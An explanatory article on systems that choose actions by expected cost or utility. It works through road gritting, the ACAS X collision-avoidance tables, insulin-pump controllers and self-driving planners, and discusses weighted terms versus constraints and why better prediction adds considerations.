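# Systems that choose actions by expected cost or expected utility, and why more is handed to them as they get smarter

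## What does it mean to choose actions by expected cost or expected utility?

Many automated systems choose what to do by predicting the possible results of each available action, scoring each result, and averaging the scores according to how likely each result is. They then take the action with the best average. When a high score is good, the average is called expected utility. When the scores count losses, engineers call it expected cost. A navigation program that looks for the quickest route works roughly this way, and so does a chess program that looks for the best move. Both are optimisers, meaning systems that compare possible actions by a score and take the one that scores best.

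Philosophers and mathematicians developed the idea from the seventeenth century onwards as an account of how a sensible person should act under uncertainty, and engineers later built it into machines. It has since become a safety issue too, because as a machine's predictions improve, people are more tempted to let it weigh more factors and act without approval. More then depends on whether its score captures what people want.

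### The parts and the formula

An optimiser of this kind needs a list of actions, a set of possible outcomes, a predictive model that gives the probability of each outcome under each action, an objective that turns each outcome into a number, and a way to search for the action with the best average. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, groups much the same material under what an agent (anything that perceives and acts) can do, what it believes and what it prefers. Designers often keep the parts separate. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, mention predictive models, state estimates, utility functions, policies and learning elements as distinct modules of a textbook design. In such a design, an engineer can install a better predictive model without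 changing the objective.

The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the system takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Without it, getting wet has a utility of 0, and staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

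If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order of preference. But leaving the umbrella now averages 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the better choice is now to leave it. The decision therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the choice.

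Poole and Mackworth's *One-Off Decisions* shows how a designer can assign utilities, using the example of a delivery robot that may fall down the stairs and can wear protective pads. The designer gives the best outcome 100 and the worst 0. If an accident with pads on seems exactly as good as a gamble with a 35% chance of the best outcome and a 65% chance of the worst, it gets a utility of 35. If preferences satisfy a set of consistency axioms, suitable numbers are guaranteed to exist, but nobody has a systematic way of finding them. LaValle (2020), in *Constructing a utility function*, says that designers mostly use trial and error, and that in the vast majority of applications they ignore the axioms. He advises against trusting a decision rule too much just because it is "optimal".

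Utility also need not be proportional to money. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper should not. The gamble pays either man 10,000 ducats on average, but losing 9,000 would ruin only the pauper.

Cost is utility with its sign reversed. If C(o) = −U(o), each action's expected cost is the negative of its expected utility, so the action with the lowest expected cost has the highest expected utility. LaValle's *Discrete Optimal Planning* describes the choice between minimising and maximising as arbitrary. Robotics and control theory typically use costs, and most AI books use rewards.

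### A worked example: gritting a road

A road authority decides each winter evening whether to grit a stretch of road. Gritting costs 2,000. If ice forms on the untreated road, the expected cost of crashes is 10,000, and gritting prevents them. (The 10,000 is already an average. It could stand for a 1 in 50 chance of a crash that costs 500,000.)

Let p be the probability of ice. Gritting costs 2,000 whether or not ice forms. Leaving the road alone has an expected cost of p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × 0, or 10,000p. The authority should grit when 10,000p is more than 2,000, which is when p exceeds 0.2.

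| Probability of ice | Expected cost if it grits | Expected cost if it does not | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | Leave the road |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 2,000 | 3,000 | Grit |

At a probability of 0.3, the road will stay clear on seven nights in ten, and the authority will have spent 2,000 on gritting it didn't need. Gritting is still the right decision on each of those nights, given what the authority could know in the evening.

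The threshold is the cost of gritting divided by the cost of ice, so doubling both leaves it at 0.2. It rests on the assumption that a certain loss of 2,000 is exactly as bad as a one-in-five chance of losing 10,000, which seems reasonable for a large public body but often would not be for a household.

Under uncertainty, somebody has to specify in the system's objective how much of one thing is worth how much of another. A single goal, such as preventing crashes, leaves this out. Poole and Mackworth give the example of a traveller who wants only to minimise the chance of injury in a car accident. That traveller would never get into a car, walk along a pavement or go down to the ground floor of a building. Likewise, an authority whose only goal was to avoid ice crashes would grit the roads every night unless ice was impossible.

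With one road and two actions, the search is easy. With forty roads and too few lorries to treat them all, there are 2<sup>40</sup> combinations of roads, about 1.1 trillion, and the program has to use shortcuts. Russell and Norvig (2021), in *What Is AI?*, accept that always taking the exactly optimal action is not feasible in complex environments because it takes too much computation. In practice, "the best action" usually means the best one the search found in the time available.

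### Decisions in sequence

Most decisions affect later ones. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray (2022) note in *Sequential Problems* that the principle of maximum expected utility also holds for a series of decisions, but that applying it then requires reasoning about future actions and observations.

Suppose the depot has salt for only one treatment, and a delivery will arrive in two days. The probability of ice is 0.3 tonight and 0.8 tomorrow. Under the one-night rule, the depot would grit tonight, since 0.3 is above 0.2. That minimizes tonight's expected cost but leaves no salt for tomorrow, so the expected cost over both nights is 2,000 + 8,000 = 10,000. Saving the salt for tomorrow halves the total, to 3,000 + 2,000 = 5,000.

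The usual mathematical form for such problems is the Markov decision process. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a model of how likely each next state is given the current state and action, a cost for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ (gamma). The discount factor is at most 1, and when it is below 1, later costs count for less. A state contains everything about the present that is relevant to what happens next. For the road authority, that would be the date, the forecast and the amount of salt in the depot. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, and solving the process means finding a policy with the lowest expected total cost from every state.

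The key to solving it is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) }.

V(s) is the lowest expected total cost that any policy can achieve from state s. The equation breaks it in two: the cost of acting now, c(s, a), plus the discounted average of the best achievable cost from whatever state s′ comes next. The system takes the action that makes the sum smallest. (With rewards in place of costs, the minimum becomes a maximum.)

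In the salt example, with γ = 1, tomorrow's value is 2,000 if the depot still has its load and 8,000 if it does not. Gritting tonight therefore scores 2,000 + 8,000 = 10,000, and waiting scores 3,000 + 2,000 = 5,000. Adding the value of the later state includes tomorrow's consequences in tonight's score. The salt is worth 6,000 tonight, which is the difference in value between a full and an empty depot.

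When γ is below 1, a program can start from any guess at the values and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equation, and the guesses will converge on the true values. But this requires a complete model of the environment, and the number of states grows very quickly as the description of the situation gets more detailed. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) writes that the algorithms developed in economics and operations research are typically limited to about a million states. Backgammon has around 10<sup>19</sup> positions and Go around 10<sup>170</sup>.

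### Planners and trained policies

There are two quite different ways to get good actions out of such a problem when an exact solution is out of reach.

A planner works out what to do on request. In model predictive control, a standard engineering method, the controller uses an internal model to simulate the near future and searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions. It carries out the first part of that sequence, then repeats the calculation from the new state.

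Reinforcement learning does most of the computation in advance. An algorithm lets a policy act, in the world or in a simulator, observes the costs or rewards that follow, and adjusts the policy to improve its average total. It doesn't need to be given the probabilities. Suppose it currently estimates the cost of leaving the road untreated on nights like tonight at 2,500. It leaves the road untreated, ice forms, and the cost is 10,000. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to that figure, to 3,250. A clear night then lowers it to 2,925. If the true probability of ice on such nights is 0.3, and the learning rate shrinks over time in the right way, the estimate settles at 3,000. In a problem with many steps, the algorithm also adds its discounted estimate for the next state, which amounts to using the Bellman equation with experience in place of known probabilities.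 The algorithm must sometimes leave an icy road untreated to learn what that costs, which is one good reason to train it in a simulator.

After training, the policy can simply map a state to an action, perhaps without ever comparing two predicted outcomes. If the price of gritting rises to 3,000, an engineer can enter the new price into the planner, and its threshold immediately moves to 0.3. A policy that learned under the old price and does not take price as an input will keep using the 0.2 threshold until someone retrains it. But a trained policy can respond very fast, and it can work in surroundings that nobody knows how to model. Reiter and colleagues find planners in use where data are scarce and a tractable model exists, and reinforcement learning where developers can generate training data in bulk.

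Many systems combine the two. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, trained a neural network that suggests moves and evaluates positions. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) explains that during play the program searches many moves ahead and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, because the network's own policy is too inaccurate to use alone. The search makes AlphaZero a much stronger player than the trained policy alone.

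### Terms in the objective, and constraints

A designer can make a system take something into account in two ways. The first is to add it to the objective as a weighted term, so that the system trades it off against everything else. In Poole and Mackworth's example of aircraft maintenance, the objective is often the company's profit, with accidents counted as one of the costs, though one might hope the objective would be to minimise accidents. The second way is to impose a constraint, a limit that an action must respect whatever its score.

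Suppose one of the authority's roads leads to a hospital, and the council wants it gritted whenever the probability of ice reaches 0.05. An engineer could add a penalty of 30,000 for ice on that road. Untreated ice then costs 40,000, and the threshold is 2,000 / 40,000 = 0.05. If a salt shortage then raises the cost of gritting to 8,000, the threshold rises to 0.2. On a night with a 0.1 chance of ice, the system leaves the hospital road untreated because the expected cost of ice is 4,000, which is less than the cost of gritting, even though nobody decided to relax the council's requirement. If the engineer had written the requirement as a constraint, the lorry would still go out at 0.05 and the authority would pay the higher price.

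Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* that training a neural network with a fixed penalty removes the required level from the problem and leaves only a weight, which an engineer can lower as part of routine tuning. Finding the right weight also takes a lot of computation. In one example, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. Searching for a suitable penalty took seven complete training runs, while a method built for constraints took one.

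Sometimes no suitable weight exists. For example, minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with the constraint that sin x is at most 0.5, gives x = π/6, where the constraint is just met. Suppose the constraint is dropped and the quantity to minimise becomes cos x + c sin x. For any weight c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0, which is well within the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no weight produces π/6. In better-behaved (convex) problems the right weight does exist, but one has to know it.

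Ramirez and colleagues think a weighted term may well be better than a constraint for a soft preference or for one aim among several. They also concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a limit that holds on the training data may fail on new data. Planners have a similar weakness, because any guarantee they offer depends on their model being accurate. If the forecast for the hospital road is wrong, the system can satisfy the 0.05 rule and still leave ice on the road.

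Uncertainty also makes absolute constraints awkward. One can write a constraint into the objective as an infinite cost, which the definition Reiter and colleagues use allows. But if a crash has infinite cost and no action brings its probability to zero, every action has infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't rank them. Russell and Norvig observe that a self-driving car with a strict goal of safety would have to stay in the garage. A usable constraint on an uncertain event therefore tends to need a tolerated probability, such as the council's 0.05, and choosing that number is a judgement about what safety is worth.

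### The standard model

Russell calls this pattern the "standard model": people define the objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. He traces it to Antoine Arnauld, who proposed in the seventeenth century that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome. Bernoulli later replaced money with utility, and in the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the theory from axioms. AI researchers adopted it as their working definition of intelligence. Russell wants to replace the model because he doubts that anyone can write down a real-world objective completely and correctly, but he does not dispute how widely it is used. Control theorists minimise a cost function, operations researchers maximise a sum of rewards, statisticians minimise an expected loss, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. Any of them could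 solve the road authority's problem using their own field's terms for the 2,000 and the 10,000, and they would get the same threshold of 0.2.

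## Which systems already choose actions this way?

The road authority is an invented example, but real organisations use programs built the same way. The University of British Columbia uses one to schedule its exams. *Optimization*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, describes one term with 30,000 students, 1,700 course sections, 52 time slots and 274 rooms, when every possible timetable gave some students clashing exams. The university therefore treated clashes as a cost. The program minimises them along with back-to-back exams and other nuisances, with a limit of 30 clashes per section.

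Aircraft collision-avoidance systems, insulin pumps and self-driving cars must predict what happens next and choose an action within minutes or seconds, whereas a timetabling program has almost nothing to predict.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Since the 1990s, large airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks possible within the next minute or so, issues an advisory, which instructs the pilots to climb, descend or level off, for example. TCAS chooses advisories by rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds, picks the direction that gives more separation, and then picks the gentlest advisory that provides enough separation. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report estimates that TCAS cuts the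 risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both do and their pilots follow the advice.

The rules have weaknesses. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, because an air traffic controller had told them to, and TCAS did not reverse its advice to the second. The collision killed 71 people. TCAS also interrupts pilots often, and in some situations more than 80% of its alerts come during normal procedures that carry no risk of collision (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*). Engineers struggle to fix such problems because changing one rule can change both the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict.

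ACAS X, the successor funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), replaces the rules with a table of expected costs. Its designers first wrote the problem as a Markov decision process. In the version for airliners, the state has five parts: the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the advisory already in force, and the time left until the two lose horizontal separation. Using that time in place of all the horizontal geometry keeps the table small. The actions are 16 advisories plus "clear of conflict", according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021). In the predictive model, the other aircraft accelerates randomly and the pilot responds after a random delay.

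The largest cost is for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a small cost, because pilots who get needless or contradictory instructions stop trusting the system.

Suppose, for illustration, that a near-collision costs 10,000 and an advisory costs 100. An advisory is worth issuing only if it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. Suppose also that the other aircraft is at almost the same height. If the system issues an advisory now, there is still a 0.5% chance of a near-collision, so the expected cost is 100 + 50 = 150. If it waits a few seconds, there is a 50% chance that the aircraft will drift apart without help. Otherwise it will have to issue the advisory later, with a 1% chance of a near-collision and an expected cost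 of 100 + 100 = 200. The expected cost of waiting is therefore half of 200, or 100, which is less than 150, so the system should wait.

ACAS X behaves like this. Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted the best action for a simplified version and found a notch in the alerting region where the two aircraft are nearly level and the best action is to hold off on alerting. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS has no such delay. The plot also had a gap in the final five seconds before a collision, because the simplified model assumed that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, so an advisory that late would add its own cost and prevent nothing. The full model allows for a wide range of delays, including quick ones, so a late alert can still be worth its cost.

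#### Solving it on the ground

Engineers solve the process before any aircraft takes off, using dynamic programming. The program starts at the moment of potential collision, where the cost of each state is known, and applies the Bellman equation backwards, one time step at a time. The 2012 version had up to 10 million states, and a single thread on a desktop computer solved it in about ten minutes. The resulting table took up about 300 megabytes.

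In flight, the system looks up the costs once a second. Its sensors are noisy, so it keeps a set of possible states with a probability for each, and averages the table's costs over them, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the aircraft are in a state where climbing costs 200 and descending costs 500, and a 30% chance that they are in one where climbing costs 900 and descending costs 100. Climbing averages 410 and descending 380, so the system advises a descent, even though climbing has the lower cost in the more likely state.

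The table is a policy computed in advance, but unlike most trained policies, it comes from an explicit model and keeps a cost for every option. A manufacturer can change how the system behaves by uploading a new table, without changing the code. The version for drones, ACAS Xu, also advises on turns. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes a state with seven variables for turn advisories and five possible advisories, from a strong left turn to a strong right. Each extra variable multiplies the size of the table, so researchers have worked on compressing it, sometimes with neural networks.

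#### What stays outside the table

Some requirements were too awkward to put in the Markov decision process, so ACAS X adds costs to the table's figures during the flight. One such cost discourages advisories to descend when the aircraft is already low. Another keeps two equipped aircraft from choosing the same direction. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other aircraft's system then adds a very large cost to every climbing advisory, which acts as a constraint. *Optimization* describes the same technique and suggests using a number larger than any possible total of the ordinary costs.

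When there are several intruders, ACAS X calculates the expected cost of each action against each intruder separately, then takes the action whose highest expected cost is lowest. It therefore doesn't minimize a single expected cost across all the intruders.

Near the ground, a separate rule suppresses all advisories. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided at low altitude over Washington, D.C. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that the FAA's programme manager, Neal Suchy, told investigators that neither TCAS nor the airliner version of ACAS X would have issued an advisory there, because of this rule. A better cost table would not have changed that. However, a prototype of the helicopter version would have warned the helicopter's crew of nearby traffic 73 seconds before the impact.

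#### Who chose the costs

Engineers set the costs by repeated tuning. They ran a version of the logic through simulations, experts compared the results with TCAS and with the design goals, and the engineers adjusted the logic and ran it again. Katz and colleagues say this took 15 months. The balance between safety and disruption had to satisfy the FAA, its European counterparts, equipment makers and pilots' associations, and researchers developed ways to infer people's preferred balance from their choices. So the ratio between the cost of a collision and the cost of an alert is better understood as a setting that produced acceptable behaviour than as an estimate of what lives are worth.

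#### Results and approval

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared TCAS and ACAS X in simulated encounters using the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X, so ACAS X removed about 46% of the risk that TCAS left.

It also alerted less often in most kinds of encounter:

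| Type of encounter | TCAS advisories | ACAS X advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 500 feet apart vertically by design | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically by design | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

Kochenderfer and colleagues report that alerts fell by 40% overall, though their counts by category add up to a fall of only about a third. These were the developers' own simulations of an early version, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. Alerts rose on parallel approaches because the designers had not modelled that procedure, and the optimiser treated two aircraft lining up side by side as a possible collision. An optional extension, ACAS Xo, now handles such operations.

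Flight tests followed, including 279 scripted encounters and a nine-month evaluation across the United States. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018 (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018). International standards have allowed ACAS Xa, the airliner version, since November 2022. European Union rules adopted in February 2025 require turbine-powered aeroplanes above 5,700 kg, or with more than 19 passenger seats, to carry either the latest TCAS or ACAS Xa.

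Approval of ACAS X is further along than its use. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) reports at least 25,000 aircraft with TCAS, and says it was unclear when the first aircraft with ACAS Xa would fly in Europe, because some components still needed approval and manufacturers had not confirmed supply. A US bill drafted after the Washington collision would press the FAA to plan for widespread adoption, but it had not been enacted a year after the accident. The helicopter version is further behind. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) put the draft standard out for comment in March 2026.

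### Insulin delivery

In an airliner, ACAS X is normally used as a tool, recommending actions that a person carries out. Automated insulin delivery works mostly as an agent because it acts on its own. It treats people with type 1 diabetes, who make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. A sensor under the skin measures their glucose about every five minutes, and a controller sets how much insulin a pump gives.

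Many insulin pump controllers use model predictive control. The controller plans doses for the next hour or more, gives only the first, and plans again at the next glucose reading. Replanning lets it correct for an unexpected meal or walk, but only partly, because insulin already delivered under the skin keeps working for hours and the pump can't remove it.

The harm from an error also depends on its direction. High glucose usually does its damage over years, though a severe shortage of insulin is dangerous much sooner. Low glucose can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness within hours. A controller whose objective penalized deviations above and below the target equally would dose insulin too aggressively.

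Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL and the wearer is equally likely to rest or exercise in the next hour. Without extra insulin, glucose will be 190 after rest or 130 after exercise. With an extra dose, it will be 130 after rest or 70 after exercise. If each point away from the target has a cost of 1, the expected cost is (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 with the extra dose and (80 + 20) / 2 = 50 without it, so the controller gives the dose. If each point below the target has a cost of 4 instead, the expected cost with the dose rises to (20 + 160) / 2 = 90, so the controller withholds it.

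But many controllers make a single forecast and treat it as certain, instead of averaging the cost over possible futures. In the example, the forecast with the dose would be 100, ten points below the target, at a cost of 40. Without the dose it would be 160, at a cost of 50. Such a controller would give the dose even with the lopsided cost, because it considers only the average reading and ignores the possible reading of 70. Designers have to make up for this with more cautious costs or with limits on the dose.

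Gondhalekar, Dassau and Doyle (2016) describe a controller for an artificial pancreas in *Periodic zone-MPC with asymmetric costs for outpatient-ready safety of an artificial pancreas to treat type 1 diabetes*. The controller aims to keep glucose within an acceptable zone, which changes with the time of day, rather than at a single value. It penalizes insulin doses above the person's usual background dose differently from doses below it, so engineers can tune the response to high glucose without changing the response to low glucose. It also has hard limits on the dose.

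Other safeguards sit outside the objective. A common one is a cap on insulin delivery based on "insulin on board", an estimate of how much earlier insulin has yet to act. The controller may not exceed this cap, however high the predicted glucose. Pumps also have their own maximum rates, and a system that loses its sensor signal typically falls back to a cautious preset dose. Engineers choose the weights and limits with clinical advice, and regulators judge the complete device on trial evidence. Wearers have a narrower choice, such as the target in Omnipod 5, a commercial system of this kind, which they can set between 110 and 150 mg/dL. Most systems also rely on the wearer to announce meals and confirm the insulin for them, because a controller that waits for glucose to rise after a meal responds too late.

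The usual measure of success is time in range, the share of the day that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Tauschmann and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, randomly assigned 86 people to use either a predictive controller or a sensor and a pump they adjusted themselves. Over 12 weeks, the controller group spent 65% of the time in range and the other group 54%, a difference of about two and a half hours a day. No one in either group had a severe episode of low glucose, but the controller's objective could not prevent one user from developing ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the tubing that delivered the insulin failed.

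### Self-driving vehicles

A self-driving car's motion planner decides the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. In the traditional design, the planner generates candidate trajectories, predicts how other road users will move, scores each candidate, and starts following the best one. It repeats this several times a second, as the insulin controller does every five minutes.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes a compact research planner of this type. The planner considers only 15 candidates, one for each combination of five target speeds and three positions across the lane. It simulates each for four seconds, assuming other vehicles hold their current speed and direction, and scores the results. If even the best candidate leads to a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes hard regardless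 of the scores. An extended version won an international planning competition in 2023.

NAVSIM, a test of driving systems that many of the same researchers released in 2024, uses a similar score. It combines progress, a safety margin (whether the car stays clear of an imminent collision) and comfort, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (5 × progress + 5 × safety margin + 2 × comfort) / 12.

If the car causes a crash with another road user or leaves the drivable area, the score is multiplied by zero.

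A car behind a cyclist on a narrow road could squeeze past, stay behind or drive along the pavement. Squeezing past gets full marks for progress and comfort but none for safety margin, so it scores 7/12, or 0.58. Staying behind gets 0.6 for progress and full marks for the other two, so it scores 10/12, or 0.83. Driving along the pavement scores 0, however quick and smooth it is. The multiplication therefore acts as a constraint, but the planner can still trade safety margin for progress.

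Traffic laws can be built in as hard limits or as weighted costs. The 2023 planner never aims above the speed limit, even when speeding would let it make more progress. Other rules work better as weighted costs. For example, a car that could never cross a solid line would get stuck behind a broken-down lorry.

At most companies, engineers set these weights, often by comparing the planner's choices with those of human drivers, and rarely publish them. Aviation is much more open. The ACAS X standard contains the decision logic as computer code, and regulators, manufacturers and unions all helped write it. Outside the planner, a car company may add an independent braking system, restrict the car to certain streets and weather, and employ remote staff to help when the car gets stuck.

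Developers have since moved towards planners that learn from recorded driving. Tesla says its version 12 software, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a neural network trained on video. In December 2025 Waymo described a large trained model that generates its cars' trajectories and a separate onboard layer that checks them. So far, this is largely the opposite of what Russell expected. He thought in 2022 that AI would probably swing back over the coming decade towards systems built from separate, well-defined modules, and he gave Waymo's self-driving cars as an example of that approach.

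A network trained to imitate good drivers learns some balance between progress and comfort, but that balance isn't stored as a weight that an engineer can look up and raise. Some learned planners produce a single trajectory without comparing alternatives. Others still propose many trajectories and choose among them using scores from a second trained network. With either kind, the checking layer matters more, because it may be the only place where a person has written down what the car must not do.

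### Six systems compared

Electricity dispatch, feed ranking and data-centre cooling apply the same pattern to quite different actions.

| System | Action | Outcome predicted | Cost or utility | Does a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS X) | Issue, change or withhold an advisory | Positions of both aircraft over the next minute or so | Large cost for a near-collision, small costs for alerts and reversals | Usually: the pilot flies the manoeuvre, though procedures require pilots to follow it |
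| Automated insulin delivery | Set the next dose | Glucose over the next hour or more | Distance from a target or zone, often with a higher charge for lows | No, except for mealtime doses in most systems |
| Vehicle motion planner | Follow one trajectory | Movement of the car and nearby road users over a few seconds | Collision risk, progress, comfort and traffic law | No, though in supervised cars a driver can take over |
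| Electricity dispatch | Set the output of each power station | Demand and flows on the network | Cost of generation, with penalties for shortages | Usually not: control-room staff supervise |
| Feed ranking | Order the posts a user sees | Clicks, comments, viewing time | Weighted sum of predicted responses | No |
| Data-centre cooling | Adjust fans, pumps and chillers | Temperature and energy use | Energy used, within temperature limits | In some systems yes, in others no |

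## Why does better prediction make it worth weighing more considerations?

Every variable that engineers add to the ACAS X cost table makes the table larger and gives them something else to predict, so a designer needs a reason to add a consideration (anything that bears on whether an outcome is good). Often the reason is that the system can now predict an effect it couldn't predict before.

Deciding case by case does worse than following a fixed rule when predictions are poor, but starts to do better as predictions improve. Any effect the system can predict then becomes a possible reason to decide differently, so it may be worth scoring. Because these effects bear on the same decision, their scores have to be in the same unit. When the system does something visibly bad, the obvious fix is to add a term for whatever it ignored.

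### When a forecast beats a fixed rule

Suppose ice forms on the road authority's stretch of road on 25% of winter nights. Never gritting costs the authority an average of 2,500 a night in crashes, while always gritting costs 2,000 a night, so without a forecast it should grit every night.

Suppose a forecast predicts ice on 80% of the nights when ice forms, and also on 30% of the nights when it doesn't. An authority that follows the forecast grits on 42.5% of nights, at an average cost of 850 a night. It leaves ice untreated on 5% of nights, which adds an average of 500. The total is 1,350 a night, about a third less than the cost of always gritting.

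An uninformative forecast predicts ice on half of all nights, whatever the weather will be. Following it costs 1,000 a night for gritting and 1,250 for missed ice. The total of 2,250 is worse than the fixed rule. In general, if a forecast catches a share h of icy nights and gives false alarms on a share f of the others, following it costs

2,500 − 2,000h + 1,500f.

That is below 2,000 when h is more than 0.25 + 0.75f. With a false-alarm rate of 30%, the forecast has to catch more than 47.5% of icy nights to be worth following.

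An optimiser with an accurate estimate of the second forecast's reliability would ignore that forecast. The probability of ice after a warning would still be 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0.2, so it would grit every night and pay 2,000. With the better forecast, the probability is 0.47 after a warning and 0.09 after an all-clear, so it would grit only after a warning. Deciding case by case does worse than the rule only when the system overestimates a forecast's reliability, which is an easy mistake to make with a new forecast.

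### A term for the river

Suppose on half of all nights, rain or meltwater would wash the salt into a river and do 1,500 worth of damage. If nobody can predict which nights those will be, gritting costs another 750 on average, or 2,750 in total. An engineer can enter 2,750 as the cost of gritting, which raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.275. The system then needs no separate term for the river.

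If the authority can predict wash-off, it should grit above a 0.2 chance of ice on nights when the salt will stay on the road, and above 0.35 on nights when it will wash off. At a 0.3 chance of ice, it grits if the salt will stay, at a cost of 2,000. If the salt will wash off, gritting would cost 3,500, so it leaves the road ungritted at an expected cost of 3,000. The average is 2,500, compared with 2,750 if it had no wash-off forecast and gritted every time.

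The wash-off forecast also has to be accurate enough to be worth following. If it is right with probability q on either kind of night, following it at a 0.3 chance of ice costs an average of 2,500 + 750(1 − q). This is less than the 2,750 it would cost to do without the forecast only when q is above two-thirds. Following a forecast no better than a coin toss would cost an average of 2,875.

Even a perfect wash-off forecast is useful only when the decision is close. At a 0.1 chance of ice, the authority leaves the road ungritted whether or not the grit would wash into the river. At 0.5, it grits either way, because gritting costs 3,500 even with wash-off, and leaving the road has an expected cost of 5,000. The forecast saves money only when the chance of ice is between 0.2 and 0.35. If the authority also had a perfect ice forecast, the probability would always be 0 or 1, and the wash-off forecast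 would save nothing. Better prediction of one thing can therefore make another not worth weighing. A newly predictable effect tends to be added to the objective when it can change decisions that are still close.

The example also shows why ice and wash-off need a common scale. The rule "don't grit before heavy rain" is right at a 0.3 chance of ice and wrong at 0.5. A rulebook could list every combination, but ten yes-or-no considerations produce 1,024 of them, while a weighted sum needs only ten weights. The drawback is that someone has to decide how much river damage is as bad as a crash.

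People tend to add terms to a cost function after someone complains, so damage that nobody notices doesn't get added this way. If anglers find dead fish below the bridge, the council will ask for harm to the river to be included in the costs. The ACAS X extension for parallel runways began similarly, in response to too many alerts.

### The cost of working out what matters

Besides a rain forecast, the river term requires somebody to discover that salt harms the river and put a figure on the damage. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb call this work judgement. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2018), they treat recent progress in AI as an improvement in prediction and work out how that affects the value of judgement.

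Their model has a safe action, which pays the same in every state of the world, and a risky action, whose payoff depends on the state. The decision-maker doesn't know what the risky action would pay in each state, and finding out requires judgement, which takes effort. Under the model's assumptions, the safe action is the better choice without any judgement. It is also better for someone who has learned through judgement that the risky action is good in one state and bad in the other, but can't tell which state is coming.

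In the gritting example, suppose still nights and windy nights are equally common, and nobody has studied what happens on either kind if the road is left ungritted. Compared with gritting, which is the safe action, leaving the road saves 2,000 if no ice forms and loses 8,000 if it does. Before any study, the two results are equally likely for each kind of night, so leaving the road loses 3,000 on average.

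Without a weather forecast, a study helps only if both kinds of night turn out to be free of ice, which has a probability of one in four. The authority would study one kind, and go on to the other only if the first result was good. If each study costs c, its expected gain is 500 − 1.5c. With a perfect forecast, the authority studies only the kind of night that is coming. Half the time it finds that it can save 2,000, so its expected gain is 1,000 − c. (It can always skip the studies and grit, for a gain of zero.)

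| Cost of one study | Gain without a forecast | Gain with a forecast | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 400 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 200 | 200 | 800 | 600 |
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

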